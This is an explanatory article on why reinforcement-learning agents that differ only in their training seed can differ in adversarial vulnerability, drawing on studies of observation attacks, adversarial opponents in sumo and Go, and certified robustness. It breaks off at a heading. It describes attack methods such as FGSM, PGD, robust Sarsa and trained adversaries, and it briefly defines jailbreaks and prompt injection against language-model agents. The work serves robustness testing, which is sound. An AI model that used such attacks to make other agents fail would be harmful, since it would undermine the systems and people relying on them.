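# Why identically trained reinforcement-learning agents can differ in adversarial vulnerability

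## What does it mean to train two agents identically and attack them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the reward over many attempts. The program is now usually a neural network, and a well-known weakness of neural networks is that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can produce badly wrong outputs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that networks trained by reinforcement learning have this weakness too.

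Training also involves chance. The network starts from random weights, and its early moves are largely random. A number called the random seed determines these random choices, so repeating the same training with a different seed produces a different network. The two networks may score equally well on the task and still differ in how easily an attacker can make them fail. This matters for safety testing because people tend to treat a test of one network as a test of the method that produced it.

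### A pole on a cart

A common beginner's task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The standard version is *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments. At every step the program receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right, and each step earns a reward of 1. Each attempt, called an episode, begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise, it ends after 500 steps.

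A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Formally, it is a function π from states to actions, or to a probability distribution over actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network with weights θ computes it. The return is the total reward of an episode, here at most 500. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, but published scores often leave the discount out. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a stated criterion, and a natural one for the pole is lasting all 500 steps. The choice of measure matters because a policy that always drops the pole at step 450 has an average return of 450 but a success rate of zero.

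### What the training seed fixes

Training two agents identically means using one training recipe for both: the same architecture, learning algorithm, environment, training budget and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). An agent is a single policy trained with one recipe and one training seed.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went through a standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, and listed the places where randomness enters. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action; the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. A training seed can control the following:

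- the initial weights of the network
- exploration, meaning the random actions an agent takes during training so as to come across new situations (in their runs the probability of such an action started at 1 and fell to 0.1 or lower)
- environment draws, such as the four starting numbers of the pole task
- batch order, since the algorithm learns from small random samples of stored experience

Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own seed so they could vary one at a time. They trained five networks per condition on the Atari game Breakout. With everything fixed, the five learning curves were identical. The standard deviation of the final scores was 43.6% of their mean when only the initial weights differed, and 6.7% when only the batches differed. Five networks are too few to rank the sources firmly, and the scores were measured without an attacker. The researchers plausibly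 suggest that a slightly different policy gathers slightly different experience, trains on it, and becomes more different still. An image classifier has no such loop because its training data don't depend on what the network does.

Two training runs can differ even with the same fixed seed. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor (GPU) that adds many numbers in parallel may not add them in the same order each time. In the Breakout experiment, this alone produced a spread of 12.4% in the final scores with every seed fixed. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the machine-learning library's manual, warns that results may also differ between processor types even with identical seeds. In simulators that run thousands of environments at once, GPU scheduling can change the order of operations and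 make two runs with the same seed diverge, according to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025). *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect more cleanly in a language model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, they trained a small model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the hardware split up each batch, which in exact arithmetic makes no difference to the training signal. Across six such splits, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.33 and 0.46, while the rate at which the model admitted a failed attempt ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. All five repeats of one split reproduced its result bit for bit. Admitting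 failure is not resistance to attack, so these figures can't be applied directly to adversarial vulnerability. They do suggest that an agent that differs only in its seed should be treated as another random draw from everything the training recipe leaves to chance.

How much a seed controls also depends on where training starts. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm policies learned from demonstrations, the seed sets the initial weights of the two policies trained from scratch, but it affects only sampling order and noise for the two that start from a pretrained network. Agents that start from the same pretrained network have more in common than agents trained from scratch, so comparing them captures less of the possible variation.

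### Evaluation seeds and attack seeds

Papers also use the word "seed" for two other numbers, neither of which affects the agent's weights. An evaluation seed determines the episodes used to test a trained agent. In the pole task, it sets the starting positions, and Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* shows how to pass it in when an episode begins. An attack seed determines the random choices within an attack, typically the starting point of the search for a harmful input.

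*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies robots finding their way across a small grid. Ahmed fine-tuned a policy with three different seeds, tested every method on the same fixed set of maps, and in one check restarted the attack from five random points. The three fine-tuned agents all started from the same earlier training run, so the spread in their results shows only how much the last stage of training varies. Results could well vary more if the whole training process were repeated.

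"Three seeds" can also refer to repeated evaluations of one trained agent instead of separate training runs. In *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested six agents, one for each pairing of three algorithms with two environments. They ran each test with 3 random seeds and 40 episodes per seed at every attack strength. Repeating the tests this way makes the measurement of each agent more reliable, but it doesn't show how a second agent trained with the same recipe would perform.

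### Changing what the agent observes

A threat model states what an attacker can do. The most studied one in reinforcement learning lets the attacker alter only the agent's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the environment is in state s, the attacker shows the agent a false state, ν(s), from a permitted set of nearby states. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s. On the cart, the attack changes the sensor's reading of the pole's angle but not the angle itself. The permitted set usually contains every observation in which each value is within ε, the perturbation budget, of the true value.

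An ideal attacker would choose the false readings that minimise the return over the whole episode. That is hard to compute for a large network, so most attacks settle for making the currently preferred action less likely, one step at a time. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues took over from image classification:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the observation, θ is the network's weights, and y is the policy's output, a weighting over the possible actions. The loss J rises as the preferred action becomes less probable. For each input value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which J rises. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size, and multiplying by ε moves every value by the full budget. The agent then receives x + η instead of x.

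An invented policy for the cart makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose it multiplies the four readings by the weights (0.2, 0.5, 4, 1.5), adds up the results, and pushes right if the sum is positive. For the readings (0.02, −0.10, 0.01, 0.03) the sum is 0.039, so it pushes right. All the weights are positive, so the attack lowers every reading by ε. With ε = 0.01 the sum falls by 0.01 × 6.2 = 0.062, to −0.023, and the cart gets a push to the left. A policy with weights (0, 0, 4, 1) also pushes right on the true readings, with a sum of 0.07, but the same budget takes only 0.05 off it and the push stays the same. (A single ε for metres and radians alike is rather arbitrary. With image pixels, which share one scale, it makes more sense.)

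The formula gives the best possible attack on a rule this simple, but only approximates it for a neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on the approximation by taking several smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving any result that exceeds the budget back within it.

FGSM sometimes does more damage than PGD over a whole episode, even though PGD should be the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues attacked agents in a simulated moon landing and averaged the return over a range of attack budgets. An agent trained with deep Q-learning kept 79% of its clean score under FGSM and 85% under PGD, while one trained with soft actor-critic kept 97% under FGSM and 59% under PGD. Both attacks target the current action rather than the return, which may partly explain the reversal. A figure for performance under attack means little without the name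 of the attack and its budget.

Computing the gradient requires the agent's weights. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks them trains another agent, computes the changes on that agent, and uses them against the target. Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who has the environment, algorithm, hyperparameters and architecture, and lacks only the random initialisation.

### An opponent in the same environment

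An attacker often cannot edit an agent's inputs directly but can still influence them. A pedestrian, for example, cannot change the pixels in a car's camera image but can step into the road. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) bases its threat model on this kind of influence. Two players share an environment, and the victim's policy is frozen. The attacker trains the other player, called an adversarial policy, by ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for beating that victim. Because the victim is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, observing its actions without needing access to its weights.

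One of their games pits a simulated humanoid runner against a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, lying on the ground in contorted positions. When Gleave and colleagues hid this blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. So the blocker had been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

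The pole task has a single player, so an equivalent attack would need a second cart on the same track. The first cart would read the second's position, and the attacker would train the second to move so that the first drops its pole. This threat model has no ε, and the attacker is limited instead by what the opponent's body can do in the shared environment. An agent that withstands small sensor errors may still lose to such an opponent.

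### Equal scores, unequal agents

Clean success is an agent's success rate, or its return, when nobody interferes, and attacked success is the same measure under a specified attack. The gap between them can be large. For example, Ahmed's unprotected policy scored 95.8% on clean inputs and 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings.

Attacked success can flatter an agent, because a better attack might exist that nobody has tried. Certified robustness comes at the problem from the safe side. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, who work with image classifiers, state the property for a network f and an input x:

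for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x)

This means that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for each input, and certified robustness is the share of inputs for which it finds a proof. Le and Cao gave the verifier five minutes per input, so an input without a proof may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have run out of time. For the cart, a proof would show that no sensor error up to ε changes the push at one particular moment, but it would not guarantee that the agent lasts 500 steps.

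In this example, three agents share a training recipe but have different training seeds. They face the same test episodes and the same attack at the same budget. The numbers are invented.

| Invented agent | Clean success | Attacked success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 20% |

The between-seed spread, the variation among agents that differ only in training seed, is zero for clean success, but attacked success has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average attacked success is 50%, which matches B but is far from the results for A and C. A laboratory that trained only A would call the recipe fairly robust, and one that trained only C would call it broken, even though both had measured correctly. Researchers call the underlying condition underspecification, meaning that many different models satisfy the training and test criteria equally well.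 People usually choose an agent by its clean success, which gives no reason to prefer A to C.

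## How much does vulnerability differ between seeds?

To replace the invented agents A, B and C with real ones, an experiment would need to train many agents with one recipe and different training seeds, keep those with equal clean success, run the same attack on each at the same budget, and publish a result for every agent instead of an average. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does all of this has turned up, though one may well exist. Several come close, but equal clean success is most often missing.

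The omission matters because an agent that has learned its task badly will probably score badly under attack too. Differences in success under attack may therefore partly reflect how well each agent learned the task rather than how well it resists attack.

### The nearest recent experiments

Ahmed trained the path-finding study's main defence with three seeds and attacked all three agents, because "robustness numbers in deep RL are well known to move with the seed". All three did better than a policy trained only on attacked observations, on both of the study's measures. The spread between seeds is less informative than this consistent ranking, because the three runs share their earlier training.

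*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) used eight seeds per setting and tested the agents with and without an attacker. In one simulated task, two of the eight seeds typically settled on a poor policy even without an attacker, and in one less stable setting three did. Averaging the scores under attack over all eight seeds would mix agents that are easy to attack with agents that never learned the task. The researchers compare medians under attack, which limits the influence of the failed runs, but the remaining agents can still differ in skill.

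In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot policies trained from different seeds learned visibly different ways to put a peg into a hole. Some turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation, but it needs precise timing and an accurate gripper, and it was prone to failure on a real robot. So the researchers trained policies from several seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success rate under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

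This is close to the case of A and C, with two agents that both manage the task in simulation and one of them far more fragile. But the researchers describe the difference rather than put a number on it, and random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. (An attacker looks for the one disturbance that does the most harm, while noise is unlikely to hit on it.)

Differences in vulnerability between seeds are better documented for image classifiers, where Le and Cao measured a gap of 83 percentage points in certified robustness between the best and worst of ten seeds.

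### Three sumo wrestlers

The starkest numbers for reinforcement learning come from an older study by Gleave and colleagues, in which an adversarial blocker won by lying on the ground. They attacked several agents that a team at OpenAI had trained with different random seeds and released publicly. Each agent had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of its opponent.

Three of the released agents play *Sumo Humans*, in which two simulated humanoids meet in a round arena and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, using different attack seeds. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps and earned a reward only for winning. For each victim, the researchers kept the best of the five adversaries and ran 1,000 bouts with it.

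The adversaries could not use the blocker's method in this game, because an agent that lies down loses at once. They learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. Victim 1 fell over while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary and lost 88% of its bouts. The same method of attack won only 62% of bouts against victim 2 and 45% against victim 3. The three rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points and a range of 43. With 1,000 bouts per victim, chance accounts for only about three points either way in each rate.

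The three wrestlers behind this 43-point difference were not equally good agents. Clean success in a two-player game depends on the opponent, so the natural measure is a victim's record against normal opponents, and these records differed. Gleave said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that the pretrained sumo agents "had quite different win rates against each other".

In the slides of a talk, Gleave and colleagues give win rates in Sumo Humans of 71% for a normal opponent and 63% for the adversary, apparently both against victim 2. If so, victim 2 lost more often to a normal opponent than to the one trained specifically to beat it. In the other two games, the adversary won more often than a normal opponent. The adversarial goalie won 93% of penalty kicks, compared with 80% for a normal goalie, and the adversarial blocker's gain over a normal blocker was even larger.

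The same problem affects victim 3. The adversary's 45% was also below what the best normal opponent achieved, and this has a consequence for how to interpret the number. Write W(α, v) for the share of bouts that opponent α wins against victim v. The quantity a safety tester would like to know is the victim's exploitability, its losses against the worst possible opponent:

E(v) = max over α of W(α, v)

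Nobody can test every opponent, so the tested opponents give only a lower bound on a victim's exploitability, E(v). The bound is 88% for victim 1, 71% for victim 2, and somewhere above 45% for victim 3. For victims 2 and 3, the bound comes from a normal opponent that did better than the adversary. The attack therefore failed to find the worst case for these two victims, and their true exploitability could be close to victim 1's or even higher.

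The OpenAI team trained the agents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, a range that covers several games. If the three wrestlers trained for different lengths of time within that range, they differ in more than their seeds.

The experiment does provide evidence that the three seeds led to different ways of fighting. Gleave and colleagues recorded the internal activity of victim 1's network while it played normal opponent 1, and fitted a statistical model to that activity. They then used the model to measure how typical the activity was against other opponents. In the penalty shootout, normal opponents from other seeds produced activity almost as typical as fresh data from opponent 1. In Sumo Humans, they produced activity as unusual as an opponent making random movements did. Self-play in Sumo may therefore settle on several distinct styles, only some of which cope with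 a kneeling opponent. It would be risky to assume a similar spread in vulnerability in games where the seeds converge on one style.

Gleave suggested a practical use for such differences in the interview with Filan. A developer can run self-play with several seeds and check whether the resulting agents beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If they do, an agent's win against one opponent is weak evidence that it will beat another, which should worry anyone planning to rely on a single agent. Finding no circle doesn't guarantee that an agent is robust, since a handful of seeds covers only a small part of the possible policies.

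### What later attacks changed

Later work has confirmed that agents trained by self-play have this weakness and has shown that its measured size depends heavily on the attack. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) tested several attacks against the same baseline victim in Sumo Humans. Two earlier attack methods won 22% and 36% of bouts, and two new ones won 73% and 72%. Changing the attack therefore moved the win rate by as much as 51 points, more than the 43-point difference between the sumo victims with different seeds.

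Measured vulnerability also depends on the scoring rule. The attack that won 22% of bouts won or drew 61%, because it had mostly learned to force draws. Under the game's original rule, a wrestler that falls before anyone touches it gets a draw. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss, so win rates from different papers on this game are not directly comparable, even for the same victim.

Another doubt about the early results was that the simulated wrestlers weren't very good. Gleave told Filan that it was still unclear whether the method could beat a state-of-the-art system, and expected programs that look several moves ahead to be much harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method could beat such a system in the board game Go, where its adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program running at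 superhuman settings. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

The same project also found a large difference between victims. Its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that an adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program. That adversary wasn't trained specifically to beat Leela Zero, and the two programs come from different developers and differ in far more than a seed. The result shows that strong play alone doesn't determine how an agent fares against a given adversary, but we can't infer from it how much of the variation a seed would produce.

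The sumo comparison probably stops at three agents because training more victims would take much more compute than attacking them. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. Five attempts on one victim use 100 million time steps in total, while training the victim took at least 680 million.

### How far apart can equally successful agents be?

Zhang and colleagues worked with much smaller tasks and could train more agents. They also developed some theory that helps show what the experiments should measure. As before, their attacker falsifies only the agent's observations.

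They illustrate this with an environment that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and staying earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. Rewards shrink by 1% per step, so an agent that earns a reward at every step collects 100 in total. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

Take two policies from their calculations and start every episode in state 2:

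| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Always stay | 100 | 100 |

Without an attacker, both agents stay in state 2 forever and collect the full reward. The attacker defeats the policy in the first row by showing it state 1 when it is in state 2. The agent moves on, earns nothing, and ends up in state 1, where the attacker keeps it by showing it state 2. The policy in the second row does not depend on the observed state, so false readings have no effect on it.

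The two policies differ only in what they do in state 1, which undisturbed play from state 2 never reaches. An agent learns about state 1 in training only if exploration takes it there, which depends partly on the seed. So in principle, two agents can have equal clean success and still differ as much as possible under attack. If an episode could start in state 1, the policy that always stays would earn nothing there, and the difference would show up in clean success.

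Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do. Let V(s) be the return an agent can expect from state s without interference, and Ṽ(s) the return under the worst possible attack. Then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Here ŝ is any false reading the attacker may show in state s. D is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for the true reading and for the false one. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability under both readings. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R, where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest absolute value of the reward.

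The right-hand side does not include the clean score. Two agents can have the same V but very different values of D, so the theorem can give one a much stronger guarantee than the other. In practice the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the return can never exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.005, which means that false readings hardly change the agent's behaviour. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that training should reduce D. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on such changes in behaviour to standard training algorithms and mark the result with the prefix SA, for "state-adversarial".

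### Fifteen agents at a time

Their main experiments train three simulated bodies to move: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Humanoid. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Training took 2 million time steps for Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million for Humanoid, a tiny fraction of what the sumo wrestlers needed.

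Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on each agent and recorded the lowest reward that any of them produced. One attack picks a false reading at random. The maximal action difference attack searches for the false reading that changes the agent's action the most. In the robust Sarsa attack, the attacker first observes the frozen agent and learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action, then searches for false readings that lead the agent to choose a bad one. The other two are an older attack based on value estimates and a combination of robust Sarsa with maximal action difference.

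The results for one ordinary PPO agent per body show how much depends on this choice:

| Body | Clean reward | Random readings | Maximal action difference | Lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |

The Walker2d agent kept 97% of its reward under the maximal action difference attack and 20% under robust Sarsa. Using only the first attack would have made this agent look almost immune. An attack may work well on one agent and miss another's weakness, so a difference between two seeds under a single attack could disappear or reverse under a stronger one. Taking the lowest reward across the five attacks reduces this risk. Random readings did very little harm, which is a reason to be cautious about using noise to pick the most robust seed.

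Because PPO results can vary widely between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per body with ordinary PPO and at least 15 with SA-PPO, then attacked every agent. Of the work from this period, theirs comes closest to the experiment described at the start, in which many agents are trained the same way and each faces a strong attack.

In the box plots of the results, each box covers the middle half of the agents, a line inside it marks the median, and further lines extend to the best and worst agents. The SA-PPO agents earned higher rewards under attack than the PPO agents at the median and at both edges of the box. This is good evidence that the penalty helps a typical agent. But we can learn little from medians and quartiles about the worst seed, which may be the one somebody deploys.

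The plots also can't answer the question about equally successful agents, because clean rewards and attacked rewards appear in separate charts. A reader can see how much each varies but not which clean reward belongs to which attacked reward. An invented example with four agents shows what gets lost:

| Invented agent | Clean reward | Attacked reward, case 1 | Attacked reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
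| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both cases produce the same pair of box plots. In case 1, agents with equal clean rewards are equally vulnerable, and all the variation under attack comes from differences in skill. In case 2, clean reward does not predict attacked reward, which differs by a factor of two between equally skilled agents.

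A standard identity from statistics makes the distinction precise. If C is the clean reward of an agent with a random seed and A its attacked reward, then

Var(A) = Var(E[A | C]) + E[Var(A | C)]

The first term on the right is the variation in attacked reward that goes along with clean reward. The second is the average variation in attacked reward among agents with the same clean reward, which a buyer choosing between such agents needs to know. The second term is zero in case 1, and the first is zero in case 2. The box plots show the total on the left but not how it divides between the two terms. A scatter plot of attacked reward against clean reward, with one point per agent, would be enough to estimate that division.

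### Plus-or-minus figures that don't measure seeds

Papers in this field often report results in the form 734 ± 45, the Hopper agent's score under the strongest attack in the tables of Zhang and colleagues. The 45 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes of one agent, not the variation between training runs. It shows that this agent did about equally badly every time. Another agent trained with the same recipe might score 1,500 just as consistently, and the ± 45 would not show this.

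The spread across episodes can be large even for a single agent. A Walker2d agent trained with one version of their penalty scored 1,986 ± 1,993 under attack, because the same network collapsed in some episodes and did well in others. This spread doesn't include other seeds, so it isn't evidence that the training method gives very different results from one seed to the next.

For another algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single action for each state, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting. Their main table reports only the agent with the median reward under the strongest attack. This is a sensible way to keep one lucky or unlucky run from deciding a comparison between methods, but it also removes the variation between seeds from the table. The clean reward in the table comes from the same agent, so it isn't necessarily the median clean reward.

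One column of that table compares agents with equal clean success, but they differ in training method rather than seed. In *InvertedPendulum*, a pole-balancing task much like the earlier cart example, several of the agents reached a clean reward of 1,000 with no variation over 50 episodes. Under attack, the ordinary DDPG agent scored 92. An agent trained with the penalty scored 423 if the training estimated the worst false reading by a search, and 1,000 if it used a mathematical upper bound. The range is even wider in the Atari game Pong, where an ordinary agent won every game 21–0 on clean inputs and lost every game 21–0 under attack, while an agent trained with the penalty won 21–0 in both conditions.

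These cases show that a trained network with a perfect clean score, like a toy example, can get any score under attack, from the lowest to the highest. They also suggest an easy way to run the missing experiment. On a task where most seeds reach the maximum score, researchers wouldn't need to match agents by clean score, so they could attack 20 or 30 of them and report every result. The maximum would hide some differences in skill, since two agents with perfect scores may have different margins for error, but this is also true of the agents people compare in practice.

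In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) recommends testing safety-critical policies by attacking them. He does so because the victim policies he studied performed well on average but extremely badly in the worst case, and the adversaries did not look like difficult opponents to a human. Given the current evidence on seeds, the safest way to follow this recommendation is to attack the specific agent that will be used.

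### Language-model agents

All of these agents are small networks that move simulated bodies, steer robots or play games. Many agents now in use are language models that read documents, run programs and use websites, and they face different attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to try to get the agent to follow it.

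The corresponding experiment on language-model agents would start from one pretrained model and repeat the later training, either fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning, several times with only the seed changed. The researcher would check that the agents complete equally many ordinary tasks, then run the same jailbreaks and injections on each and report every agent's failure rate. None of the studies above does this, so they give no figures to compare with the sumo wrestlers' 88%, 62% and 45%. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

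In the closest result, on arithmetic puzzles, Feng and colleagues show that across repeated reinforcement-learning runs on one language model, chance can largely determine whether the model admits failure, a safety-relevant habit. The tendency to obey a hidden instruction may vary either more or less than that habit.

It isn't obvious whether runs that start from one pretrained model would differ more or less than the sumo wrestlers. They presumably inherit many of that model's weaknesses, which should make them more alike. But refusals may come mainly from a short final stage of training, which is the part the seed would change. Developers who train such a model more than once could find out by comparing the agents they already have.

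## Is the difference real or a measurement error?

When two agents trained with the same recipe score differently under attack, the training seed is only one possible reason. At least four things can move the score:

- The training seed gives the agents different weights. This is the effect a researcher wants to measure.
- The evaluation episodes are a limited sample, and one agent may happen to get easier starting positions.
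- The attack has a seed of its own, so rerunning it can give a different result.
- The attack may be too weak to find a particular agent's weakness.

Testing on more episodes averages out chance differences between episodes, and rerunning the attack averages out chance differences between its runs. Neither helps if the attack is weak, because repeating it only measures more precisely how the agent performs against that weak attack.

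Suppose a researcher attacks every agent with m different attack seeds and runs n episodes for each. The variance of the agents' average scores is then roughly

Var(score) = σ²_seed + σ²_attack / m + σ²_episode / (m·n)

Here σ²_seed is the variance between agents that would remain after unlimited testing, and σ²_attack is the variance from rerunning the attack on one agent. σ²_episode is the variance of a single episode's outcome, which equals p(1 − p) if the agent succeeds with probability p. Attack strength has no term because it shifts scores systematically instead of adding variance.

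### Five agents, 100 episodes each

In an invented example, five agents trained with the same recipe each face the same attack for 100 episodes. They succeed in 82, 74, 55, 38 and 21 episodes, a mean of 54. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2,530. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of agents) gives a variance of 632.5, so the observed standard deviation is about 25 percentage points.

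Some of the spread between agents comes from chance in the sampled episodes. For the first agent, sampling 100 episodes gives a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 / 100, or 14.8 squared percentage points. The average over the five agents is 19.8, a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Subtracting variances, rather than standard deviations, gives 632.5 − 19.8 = 612.7, which is a standard deviation of 24.8 points, so almost all of the spread remains.

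Subtracting the variation due to episode luck can also leave nothing. If the five agents had succeeded in 58, 55, 54, 52 and 48 episodes, the observed standard deviation would be 3.7 points, but episode luck alone would produce about 5. We would then have no evidence that the seed matters, even though the best agent scored ten points higher than the worst.

If the researcher ran the attack only once per agent, the standard deviation of 24.8 points includes random variation in the attack as well as differences between agents, and the researcher can't separate them. Suppose that repeated attacks on the same agent gave scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between seeds would then fall to 612.7 − 100 = 512.7, and the standard deviation to 22.6 points.

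The example shows clearly that the seeds differ, but five agents are too few to estimate the size of the spread precisely. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 15 to 72 points, and the upper end is impossible because percentages can't have a standard deviation above 50.

The same subtraction hardly changes the result for the three sumo wrestlers, because with 1,000 bouts each, chance variation between bouts accounts for 1.4 of the 21.7 points.

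### Two Walker2d agents and two attacks

Two published agents for Walker2d, the simulated two-legged body, show how much results can depend on the attack. Both were trained with ordinary PPO. One comes from the 2020 study that trained at least 15 agents per body. The other comes from a follow-up by the same group, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which reports the agent's reward under several attacks, all with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

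| Condition | 2020 agent | 2021 agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4,620 | 4,472 |
| Random false readings | 4,480 | 3,007 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,469 | 2,869 |
| Robust Sarsa | 914 | 1,336 |

The clean rewards differ by only 3%. The 2020 agent seems far more robust under the maximal action difference attack, but it is less robust under the robust Sarsa attack, which targets long-run reward. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, and both gaps under attack are more than four times their standard error, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain them.

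The two agents share much of their training recipe. Both trained for 2 million steps and have two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues state that they reused the earlier hyperparameters for this body and the same 30 settings for robust Sarsa. But the published learning rates differ: the 2020 study lists 0.0003 for Walker2d and 0.0004 for Hopper, and the 2021 study lists the reverse. One of the lists may contain an error, or the agents may differ in recipe as well as seed.

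The attacks may not match either. Both studies include a Walker2d agent trained with the SA penalty on changes in behaviour, with a clean reward of 4,487 and a standard deviation of 61. It looks like the same agent, yet its reward under the robust Sarsa attack is 2,168 in the first study and 3,808 in the second. Either the attacks ran differently, or the matching clean figures belong to different agents. The reversal in the table therefore illustrates what can happen, but it is weak evidence about what a change of seed does.

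### Training an adversary for each agent

The 2021 study's main contribution is a stronger attack. Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference both choose false readings by a fixed rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning. Other researchers had trained opponents for the sumo wrestlers in much the same way, but this attacker only changes what the agent observes.

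Once the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem:

1. It observes the true state s.
2. Its action is a change Δ to the reading, and the program clips s + Δ to the perturbation budget.
3. The agent acts on the false reading, and the environment moves on from s.
4. If the agent earns a reward r, the attacker earns −r.

The best policy for this problem is the worst possible attack on that agent. Zhang and colleagues solved for it exactly in a small grid, so attack strength was no longer a source of error. They showed that the attacker could repeatedly steer an agent into the same trap. For larger tasks, they trained a neural network as the attacker, and because a trained network only approximates the best policy, they put "optimal" in quotation marks. The attacker needs no access to the agent's weights.

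The trained attacker reduced the rewards of ordinary PPO agents much more than earlier attacks did. An agent controlling a four-legged body called Ant scored 5,687 without an attack. Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack, cut this to 268, roughly the score of an agent that has stopped moving. The trained attacker lowered it to −872 by making the agent walk backwards.

The choice of attack also changed rankings under matched conditions. In Hopper, an ordinary agent scored 794 under robust Sarsa and 636 under the trained attacker, the stronger of the two attacks. An agent that had practised against an older, weaker attack during training scored 1,219 and 291 respectively. The second agent therefore looks more robust than the first under robust Sarsa but less robust under the trained attacker. These agents differ in training method, not seed, but the same mechanism could also reverse the ranking of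 agents that differ only in seed.

The trained attacker's strength depends partly on its own settings, such as its learning rate. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers per agent with different settings and kept the lowest reward. The robust Sarsa attack still lowered the reward further on 5 of the 28 agents in the full results. The trained attacker is guaranteed to be optimal only if training finds the exact solution, and even 200 attempts can miss it.

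Keeping the lowest of many results also introduces a bias. If an agent's true success rate is 50% against each of 200 equally strong attackers, and each rate is measured on 50 episodes, the results will scatter around 50% and the lowest will be about 31% by luck alone. The remedy is to pick the strongest attacker and then measure the agent against it again on fresh episodes. Without this step, an agent that faced more attackers will look more vulnerable even if it isn't, so a comparison between seeds should at least use the same number of attackers for each.

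### The median of 21 agents

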